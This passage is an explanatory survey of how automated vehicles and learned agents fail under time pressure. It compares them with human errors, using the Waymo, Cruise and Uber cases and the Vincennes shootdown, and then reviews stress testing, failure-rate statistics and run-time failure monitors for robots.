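On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

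The update may have lowered the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and NHTSA's query, so even a much lower rate could have produced more incidents after the update. The public cannot check this because NHTSA's total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

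The later incidents may also have other causes. The January case depended on the assistant's answer, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car's software had determined that it was blocking the bus. The NTSB is also investigating a pass in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. NHTSA is seeking to establish what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy is adequate, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Until the causes are known, the incidents show only that the update did not end the behaviour.

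### Santa Monica, 2026: a quick reaction or a late one?

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, walked towards its front, and hurried across the road through the gap between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph, where the limit was 25 mph. It braked but struck her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

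The NTSB has not published the speed at impact. Waymo told Fox News that its car hit the girl at under 6 mph and had detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The company also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo's comparison gives both drivers the same approach speed and measures how quickly they brake once the child appears. If both brake at 7 m/s², the difference between an impact at 14 mph and one at 6 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. That advantage would have made the injury much less severe. But an attentive person who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have slowed down before the child appeared.

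A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking at a given strength over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. Using Waymo's figures in miles per hour, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph. A 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. This calculation illustrates the effect of speed but doesn't reconstruct the accident, because a slower car would have reached the girl's path at a different moment.

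NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), concerns this earlier choice. The agency set out to determine whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, and whether it had kept to the posted speed limits. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs from the NTSB's description. The difference affects how much warning the car can be said to have had, because children may get out of cars queuing at a school at any moment. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and the public accounts don't show which parts of the software were learned.

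If Waymo's figures are right, the car in this case interpreted the evidence correctly and acted on it almost at once. It may have erred by approaching at a speed that left too little time.

### Small costs that outweighed rare dangers

In Tempe, the software's interpretation of the scene kept changing although the relevant facts did not. Cruise's taxi and Waymo's cars correctly stopped at first, but then acted on a worse interpretation. New evidence should be able to change a system's interpretation. These systems went wrong because each new interpretation displaced conclusions that earlier evidence supported well, and the next component acted on it as though it were certain.

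The actions that followed were all meant to prevent a common nuisance. Uber's software delayed braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, Cruise's moved the car out of a traffic lane, and Waymo's made way for buses. Each action might be the better choice in most situations that trigger it. An engineer who tunes such a rule on ordinary driving will see its benefits every day but may never see a case where it is dangerous, such as when someone is under the car.

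For Cruise and for the school buses, the time pressure came largely from these rules. The cars had already stopped and could have kept observing the scene with little downside. Faster computing would not have helped them much. In Tempe, the problem was the quality of the software's predictions during the first three seconds.

The human checks failed in different ways. The operator in Tempe missed the evidence because she was not looking at it. The same ambiguity that confused the machine may also have confused the assistant in Austin, but the NTSB has not yet established this. In both cases, the person was the last check before the car acted.

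### How often do such failures happen?

These accidents drew attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often driverless cars fail. They also involve three companies and software written over eight years, so we can't judge the risk of riding in a Waymo today from Uber's 2018 test car.

In December 2025, Waymo claimed that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By November 2026, it was claiming 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. If these figures are right, Waymo's cars could still have a much better record than human drivers despite the Santa Monica collision. But Waymo calculated both figures itself,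 and they are ratios rather than crashes per mile. Checking them would require the number of crashes, the miles driven, and a human comparison group on similar roads.

Driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, so these comparisons leave out the school-bus incidents. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. Over the seven weeks in which Waymo's 12 citations occurred, that comes to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The actual rate of violations is at least this high, since the police don't witness all of them. Miles are also a poor measure of exposure, because a car that drives all night may never meet a school bus. The number of times Waymo's cars met one with its signals on is not public.

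Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and that no collision had occurred. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations in total. Even if none led to a collision, the chance of a collision on each pass could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

A good average safety record over past miles also gives limited assurance about the next software version. The August 2025 release spread the school-bus fault to about 3,000 cars within weeks, after the fleet had driven 100 million miles.

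## How do these errors differ from human errors under the same pressure?

Waymo's figures compare how often its cars and human drivers crash, but not what errors each makes. People also have to act before the evidence is clear, and psychologists have measured how hurrying changes their decisions.

### Hurried people settle for less evidence

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the diffusion model, a continuous version of Wald's test. Its drift rate is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. Its boundary separation is the distance between the thresholds for the two answers and corresponds to the required lead in Wald's test. Its non-decision time covers everything else, such as pressing the button. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that lowering the boundary separation produces faster answers and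 more errors.

A person who makes more mistakes when hurried may be demanding less evidence or taking it in less well. The diffusion model can separate the two, because they affect accuracy and response times differently. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* fitted the model to the answers of children told to be either fast or accurate. When the instructions stressed speed, boundary separation (how much evidence the children required) shrank, and the data favoured this effect over no effect by more than 100 to 1. For drift rate (how well they took evidence in), the data favoured no effect by about 14 to 1. So the children took in evidence as well as before but stopped sooner. Their non-decision time also fell, which means that some of the extra speed came from outside the decision.

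People also demand more evidence when the task is harder. In *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise*, participants raised their thresholds in the harder version of a task, which helped make up for evidence that arrived more slowly.

People can also save time by using fewer cues. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 39 people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. With 90 seconds, they read 166 words a minute and skipped 31% of the words. With 30 seconds, they read 192 words a minute, skipped 39% and went back to earlier words less often. Reading about 16% faster could make up for little of the lost time.

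Experts under pressure often don't compare options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed commanders of firefighting crews about unusual incidents that had demanded expertise. They found signs that the commander had compared options in fewer than 12% of the 156 decisions covered. In over 80%, the commander recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the action typical for it. Klein and colleagues call this a recognition-primed decision.

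A commander who decides this way considers one interpretation instead of gathering evidence for and against two. This is quick, and it works as long as the situation is what it appears to be. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, notes that the model can also help explain bad decisions. However, the percentages come from interviews held after the event, and people may forget an option they considered only briefly.

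### The airliner that seemed to descend

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his findings and his superiors' comments make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's altitude throughout, so investigators could compare the crew's reports with the data on their consoles.

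The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off towards it from an airfield that military aircraft also used. About three minutes later, a crew member picked up a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. He had selected the approaching aircraft on his display, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept reading transponder signals from around the airfield, so the code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. This was a stale state in the sense used earlier, since the crew attributed a signal from the airfield to an aircraft that had already left it.

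The aircraft didn't answer the ship's warnings. The captain had intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed ranges and altitudes to the officers, began to report that the aircraft was descending. Twenty to 30 seconds later, the captain decided to fire. The table compares the recorded altitude with what crew members remembered.

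| Recorded range | Recorded altitude | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10, as the first missile left | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet and falling (the coordinator), 7,800 feet (another operator) |
| 8, as the missile hit | 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet |

The aircraft had climbed the whole time. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, and concluded from their analysis that stress and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. Once the coordinator was convinced he was tracking an F-14, he seems to have made the data fit the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

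The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to commercial aircraft, although commercial flights were common in the region.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out only the range, which listeners took for the altitude, or may have swapped the two numbers on his screen. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so anyone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have heard a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. According to General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, the coordinator reported that same rate. The coordinator also remembered an altitude of 10,000 feet at a range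 of 10 miles.

The timing also supports the simpler explanation. The captain kept receiving correct altitudes for about three minutes after the crew had decided that the aircraft was an F-14, so the expectation alone doesn't explain why the altitudes became wrong when they did. Crist himself thought stress was the more reasonable explanation, because the coordinator's console would have shown the altitude rising.

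Expectation better explains why nobody caught the mistake. The captain's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it, and told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him. Some of the evidence for distorted perception also seems to reflect errors of memory. The investigators traced one supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the sea.

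The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. All three were senior officers judging their own forces. Crowe had also told the public soon after the shootdown that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

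### What sets the limit

Attention was scarce on the Vincennes. The correct altitude was available throughout, but the captain was busy with the gunboats, and the large screens he shared with his senior officers couldn't show altitude in real time. A learned agent usually processes its whole input each time it runs its network. It is limited by how long each run takes and how often it gets a new observation, and engineers can often improve both with faster hardware. People can't speed up their brains this way, so they divide the work among a crew, which can introduce errors when one person reports to another.

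People are still much faster than today's language-model agents at simple actions, as they were in Tang and colleagues' games. On other tasks, the comparison depends on how much time people get. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people with very little time make the same mistakes as neural networks.

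An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer. The alteration to an image can be too small for a person to notice, and researchers had generally assumed that it did not affect human vision. Elsayed and colleagues computed alterations that fooled ten networks at once, because such images are more likely to fool other systems too. They also blurred the networks' input as human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze, so that the alterations would use only details a person could see.

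The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that masked it. They then had more than two seconds to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some images were altered to push the networks towards the wrong answer. Others had the same alteration upside down, to test whether it caused errors merely by making the image less clear. A third set showed something that matched neither answer, such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, to test whether the alteration could influence which answer people chose.

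The alterations influenced people's answers. They were small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the object correctly, so the effect depended on the short viewing time.

It is less certain why this depended on time. The networks passed information in one direction only, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. A very short view is thought to leave little time for this feedback, which may be why hurried people resemble such a network. But the experiment measured people's answers, not their brain activity, and a short view also gives them less evidence.

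### How performance falls off

People lose accuracy gradually as they have less time. In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (Subramanian, Price and colleagues, 2025), 148 people sorted photographs into 16 categories by clicking near the time of a beep. The beep sounded between 500 and 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and accuracy rose with the time allowed. The researchers fixed the response time because people who choose their own tend to take longer on hard pictures, which would have hidden the benefit of extra time.

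A standard image network can't trade accuracy for speed, because it does the same amount of computation for every picture and answers only at the end. Subramanian and colleagues therefore tested four networks that can answer early. A cascaded network, in which each stage passes on partial results before it has finished, was the most similar to people. A recurrent network, which repeatedly processes its own output, was the least similar, although researchers often favour that type as a model of human vision.

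In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) present RTNet, a network built to decide in the way the diffusion model describes. It processes each image repeatedly, each time with slightly different connection strengths drawn at random from a range learned in training. It adds up the evidence for each answer until one total reaches a threshold.

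Rafiei and colleagues compared RTNet with 60 people who identified handwritten digits obscured by noise, under instructions that stressed speed or accuracy. Each person made 960 judgements. The researchers also trained 60 copies each of RTNet and three other networks, starting each copy from a different random point. All 60 people took longer on the harder images, as did 58 copies of RTNet and 59 copies of a recurrent network called BLNet, but only 23 copies of the cascaded network did. Subramanian and colleagues ranked the networks in nearly the reverse order, but they measured how accuracy rises with time instead of how time rises with difficulty, so a network that resembles people on one measure may not resemble them on the other.

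All the networks, like the people, answered faster and less accurately under time pressure. This is only weak evidence of similarity, because the researchers had adjusted each network's threshold to match human accuracy in both conditions, and the drop in accuracy was small, at about one percentage point for RTNet. It is more informative that RTNet's accuracy, response time and confidence on individual new images correlated with people's.

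Work since then has focused on timing. In *RTify*, Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to match human reaction times directly. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports that the time a network used on each image correlated with how long people took, and that the slowest images did not account for the correlation. The human data came from more than 500,000 judgements. They measure thinking time only roughly, because people typically took one to two seconds to respond and probably spent about one second of that finding the right label on the screen and moving the mouse to it.

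These experiments all involve recognising pictures, which takes a second or two. In more complicated situations, people can lose accuracy suddenly. The officers on the Vincennes went from reporting correct altitudes to reporting a false descent within half a minute. Some machines also lose accuracy gradually, as the language models did in Wu and colleagues' hard-stop tests. Gradual decline is therefore well measured in simple recognition tasks, but it doesn't distinguish people from learned agents in general.

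### Noticing that time is short

The children in the diffusion experiment lowered their own thresholds as soon as the instructions changed, but Rafiei and colleagues chose the thresholds for RTNet, one for the speed condition and another for the accuracy condition.

A network can learn to trade accuracy for speed. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* trained a network that could keep observing before it answered, with a penalty of 0, 0.005 or 0.01 for each extra observation. With a higher penalty, the network answered sooner and made more mistakes, mainly when the evidence was noisy, and the results resembled those of monkeys in a similar task. But the network was trained separately for each penalty, so it learned how to behave under a high penalty without learning to detect that the penalty had risen. Schneider and colleagues' game-playing model comes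 closer to detecting time pressure, because the updates it received while reasoning showed how fast its environment was changing.

Language-model agents can fail to use information about the time remaining. In Sehgal and colleagues' negotiation experiments, agents often ran out of time despite a countdown at every turn. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would have done better.

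The human experiments leave a similar gap, because participants got an instruction, a beep or a known time limit. The results show that people can adjust when prompted, and how they do it, but not how reliably they notice a shortage of time on their own, especially while attending to another task. People are plausibly better at this than learned agents, but that remains a conjecture.

### Do others make the same mistake?

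People were less consistent than the neural networks in Rafiei and colleagues' experiment. Each participant saw every image twice and gave a different answer the second time for 36% of images on average. RTNet changed its answer for 20%, and the three other networks never did at a fixed threshold. Time pressure made both people and RTNet less consistent. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* treats RTNet's lower variability as a limitation of the model. Human answers also vary with attention and alertness, which RTNet does not simulate.

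Every copy of a network that always gives the same answer to the same image makes the same mistakes. Language-model agents usually have some randomness in their output, but in Li and colleagues' tests, 14 different fast systems all chose wrongly on the same 141 states.

People's errors are not independent of one another either. Geirhos and colleagues measured this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) with error consistency, which shows how much more often two observers are right or wrong on the same images than they would be by chance. The measure uses Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic:

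κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each misclassify 100 of 1,000 images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10 images and both be right on about 810, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they are actually both wrong on 55 images and both right on 855, the observed agreement is 0.91, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same images, though not necessarily with the same wrong answers, because κ depends only on whether each answer was right.

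*LAION-C* (2025) compared people with recent image models on heavily distorted pictures and found values between 0.15 and 0.45. In the example with 100 errors each, that range would give about 24 to 50 shared errors, compared with 10 by chance. So people and models get some of the same pictures wrong, but many of their errors are on different ones.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed an older benchmark and confirmed that people's errors agree more with other people's than with models'. However, the estimates for individual models were too uncertain to show which models were most like people. Some of the difference may also come from the models' input rather than from how they decide, since *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) showed that removing fine detail from images brings models' behaviour closer to people's.

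According to the same paper, κ necessarily falls towards zero as a model approaches perfect accuracy on the distorted images. If the network in the example made only 10 errors, all on images the person also got wrong, κ would be only about 0.17. A low κ is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate model makes a different type of mistake than people do.

These benchmarks varied the distortion of the images, not the time available to answer, so they don't show whether pressure makes people's errors more or less alike. The Vincennes incident suggests that pressure can do both. Three crew members supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, although perhaps not independently. But the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air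 Flight 655*, a weaker source than the official inquiry.

### Correcting the error afterwards

After the Vincennes inquiry, Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that officers confirm important reports, especially those that change just before the captain fires. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had told ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". These measures couldn't remove people's tendency to trust a report that fits their expectations. Training can reduce that tendency, but each new crew needs the same training. Similarly, correcting the remote assistant who misidentified a school bus in Austin would not correct other remote assistants.

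Software is easier to change everywhere at once than human behavior. But Waymo's school-bus fault showed that an update can spread a new error just as fast, and that a correction may not end the problem.

Investigators can also learn more from a software error than from a human one if they have the right recordings. Recordings don't fully explain a trained network's choice, but investigators can repeat it by running the same software on the same inputs, and test explanations by changing one input at a time. On the Vincennes, investigators could establish what each console had displayed but not what the coordinator had seen, heard or believed, which is partly why the inquiry ended with two explanations for the false report of a descent.

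This evidence makes it plausible that engineers can correct learned agents faster and more completely than organisations can correct people. But it comes from individual cases and does not measure how often each type of error returns.

### Is the difference one of kind?

Subramanian and colleagues write that current neural network models "lack a notion of time". On this view, people and networks differ in kind, because a person can take more or less time over a decision, while a standard network does the same computation whatever the deadline. These networks also lack the brain's feedback connections and its variability.

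Resource rationality, a framework developed by the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, leads to the opposite conclusion. It judges a way of deciding by the expected value of the resulting actions, minus a penalty for the time and computation used. On this view, many human errors result from using a limited brain well. A hurried person and an agent with a deadline face the same problem, although their penalties differ. This account fits the lower thresholds under time pressure, the readers who skipped more words, and the network that answered sooner when observations carried a larger penalty.

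Most of the evidence that these errors differ in kind from human errors comes from image networks that use a fixed amount of computation. RTNet varies both its answers and its computation time, and a reasoning model can write anywhere from ten to ten thousand tokens before it acts. So this evidence doesn't show that the errors of learned agents in general must differ in kind from human errors.

Resource rationality explains how people adjust to pressure better than it explains particular mistakes. Almost any error can be called rational by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. On the Vincennes, the air-defence adviser needed only to look at the console in front of him to avoid his error. A defender of the theory could reply that he was also relaying reports by radio during a battle, so even a glance would have taken attention from that work. Without a separate estimate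 of the effort involved, we can't tell from this case whether his error was rational. The reading experiment is a fairer test, because the researchers controlled the time limits and measured people's eye movements.

An agent may also have learned to use its time well under conditions that no longer apply. A model trained on games that pause while it thinks can sensibly reason at length, but that habit stops being sensible when the game keeps running. People always learn in real time, so training conditions, rather than the structure of brains and networks, may explain part of the difference between people and today's agents. The gains from Schneider and colleagues' real-time practice are consistent with this explanation, but they come from one small model and two simple games.

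## How can these failures be detected, in testing and in operation?

A test can reveal only the failures that its conditions allow. If a simulator pauses while an agent computes, the agent can't be late, which is why Tang and colleagues kept their simulator running. Even then, most test runs repeat ordinary situations, and a dangerous combination of time pressure and ambiguous evidence may turn up once in a million runs. Engineers can search for such combinations before deploying an agent and monitor it for signs of failure afterwards.

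### Searching a simulator for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing trains one agent to find the failures of another. In the method that *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes, the system under test, such as a car's driving software, runs in a simulator. A second agent, the solver, controls what chance would otherwise decide, such as how a pedestrian moves or how noisy the sensors are. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

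1. The solver picks the disturbances.
2. The simulator applies them and lets the system under test respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure, such as a collision, has occurred.
4. The solver receives a reward, which is higher for likelier disturbances and for reaching a failure.

By reinforcement learning, the solver gets better at finding probable routes to a crash. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the goal formally. The solver chooses the disturbances *a*₀, …, *a*ₜ to

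maximise P(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*

where *s*₀, …, *s*ₜ are the states the simulation passes through and *E* is the set of states that count as failures.

Suppose a camera misreads one frame in ten, independently of the others. Ten misreadings in a row would cause a crash, with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If three misreadings at a bad moment and seven correct readings also cause a crash, that path's probability is 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about one in 2,100. The solver's reward is higher for the second path, which is also the one engineers most need to know about.

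A solver that has not yet caused a crash has little to learn from. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a penalty for runs that end without a failure, plus an optional term that ranks those runs, for example by how close the car came to the pedestrian. The solver needs no access to the simulator's inner workings, and *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats the simulator as a black box. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that engineers can replay a crash exactly because the solver's choices fix every random element.

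Searching for failures takes many simulator runs, and realistic simulators are slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found failures in a crude, fast simulator. They then used each failure as a demonstration to train the search algorithm to cause a similar one in the realistic simulator.

### From one failure to a failure rate

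Rare-event estimation estimates the total probability of failure across all paths. The most likely path alone doesn't show how often a system fails, because thousands of less likely paths may add up to a greater risk. Suppose a crash requires three misread frames in a row at a particular moment, and each frame independently has a 1% chance of being misread. The probability of a crash is 0.01³, so ordinary simulation would need a million runs, on average, to produce one.

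Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in simulation, then reweights the results to correct for the change. If the simulator raises the probability of misreading each frame from 1% to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, so the estimated crash rate is 1/8 × 0.000008, or one in a million. A thousand such runs estimate the rate with a standard error of about 8% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million runs for the same precision.

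The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities it assumes. If glare causes the misreadings, misreading one frame makes misreading the next more likely. When a misreading has a 50% chance of repeating, the true rate of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, which is 2,500 times the estimate. Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, since the failure it identifies as most likely is only the most likely under the engineers' model of the world.

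### What a clean record is worth

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures occur, engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, every *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest remaining value of *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. At the same confidence, 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is at most about 1%. Showing that it is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

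Trials are independent only if the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Engineers often produce hundreds of scenarios by varying a few originals, and these aren't independent. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1%. If those trials are instead 30 variations on each of ten roads, and the road alone decides whether the agent fails, there are really only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%.

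Most test sets fall between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per road and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 30 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the limit is about 4%. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a robot benchmark whose 481 task variants come from ten basic tasks. One of their 95% confidence intervals became 2.3 times as wide when they treated the basic tasks, instead of the individual runs, as the independent units.

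The rule also does not hold if engineers repair an agent and then rerun the scenarios it failed, because they chose the repair to pass those scenarios. They need new scenarios, and they have to restart the count with each new version of the software.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

All these estimates depend on the conditions of use resembling the test conditions. An attacker can supply inputs that random testing would almost never include. Nassi and co-authors (2020) showed that driver-assistance systems could treat an image displayed for a split second, for instance within a roadside advertisement, as a real traffic sign. An attacker could use such an image as false evidence for braking. As a defence, they proposed a separate check of whether the object looks solid and fits its surroundings.

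A simpler defence is to ignore anything that doesn't persist for several frames, but this also delays the response to real objects and misses brief ones. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in predicting faults in computer clusters. Without requiring warning signs to persist, the system caught 69% of one type of fault instead of 42%, but the reported scores imply that about 29% of its warnings were correct, down from about 61%.

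Inputs can also delay an agent by making it compute for longer. Fan and colleagues' maths problems with a missing number had this effect on reasoning models, although the problems weren't designed to waste time. A time limit on each decision bounds this delay if it covers both the reasoning and the answer. Tests should record an agent's slowest decisions, because a few that take far too long may not be apparent from the average.

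### What a run-time monitor measures

A run-time monitor computes a score while the agent works and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Recent monitors for robots use four main kinds of signal.

**Unfamiliar inputs.** An agent is more likely to fail in situations unlike those it trained on. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which learns what successful runs look like and needs no examples of failure. One of its scores compares the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to copy the first on data from successful runs. When their outputs differ widely, the input is probably unfamiliar.

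**Disagreement within an ensemble** can signal an unfamiliar input, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones. Running them all takes a lot of computation, which is partly why Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison. Sampling several actions from a single policy and measuring how much they differ takes less computation, but is still slow for a large model. *SAFE* (2025) reports that drawing ten actions instead of one made π0 take 1.5 times as long and a related model, π0-FAST, 2.2 times as long.

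Consecutive action chunks overlap, so a monitor can detect instability over time by comparing the actions they specify for the same moment. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses this comparison. In Tempe, the software's label for the woman kept changing for several seconds, and a monitor of this kind could have flagged that.

**Internal activity.** SAFE detects failures from the values that a robot's vision-language-action model computes just before it produces an action. When a run starts to fail, these values tend to move into the same region whatever the task. A small network trained on successful and failed runs can learn to recognise that region, and it adds less than a millisecond per step.

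Researchers often set the threshold by conformal prediction. In a simple version, they record the highest score from each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest. The highest score of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the run has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. FAIL-Detect and SAFE vary the threshold during the run but offer the same type of guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches, and it no longer holds when the conditions change.

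### How accurate are the monitors?

FAIL-Detect reached a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded towels and cleaned up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. Both figures average the best of several scores in each setting, so a designer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues changed the scene, for example by crumpling the towel, detectors with thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including those in which the robot succeeded despite the unfamiliar scene.

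SAFE evaluates failure monitors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. On a scale of 100, chance is 50. On simulated tasks the monitor had not been trained on, the better version of SAFE's monitor averaged 78. Methods that scored runs by the model's uncertainty about its own output averaged 54 to 62.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (*FailureSpot*, 2026) retested SAFE with fewer training tasks. They trained it on three tasks and evaluated it on seven new ones, whereas the original experiment trained it on seven and evaluated it on three. SAFE scored between 55 and 73, depending on the policy and the version. This suggests that such a monitor needs to see many kinds of task before it generalises. The FailureSpot monitor, which also learns from labels marking when each failure began, scored about 82 with two of the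 three policies but only 50 to 56 with the third, OpenVLA.

Scoring a monitor on whole runs can make it look better than it is. All 262 failures in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' experiments were runs that reached the time limit, so counting steps alone separated them perfectly from the successes. One monitor, which measures how long the arm has gone without moving much, scored 98 on whole runs but only 64 when the researchers limited it to the early part of each run.

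### A correct alarm can come too late

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 29 metres to stop, an alarm raised 22 metres from a pedestrian can't prevent the collision, however accurate it is. For the same reason, *PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, sets a latest point for intervention in each failed run and counts any later alarm as an error.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to VLA-TuG, another monitor of internal activity. They trained it only on the part of each failed run before the failure began, so that it would learn the signs of a coming failure rather than its effects. The table shows the percentage of failures caught by the time they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The SAFE figures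 are for one of SAFE's two versions.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| Ten long tasks, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| Large task set, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
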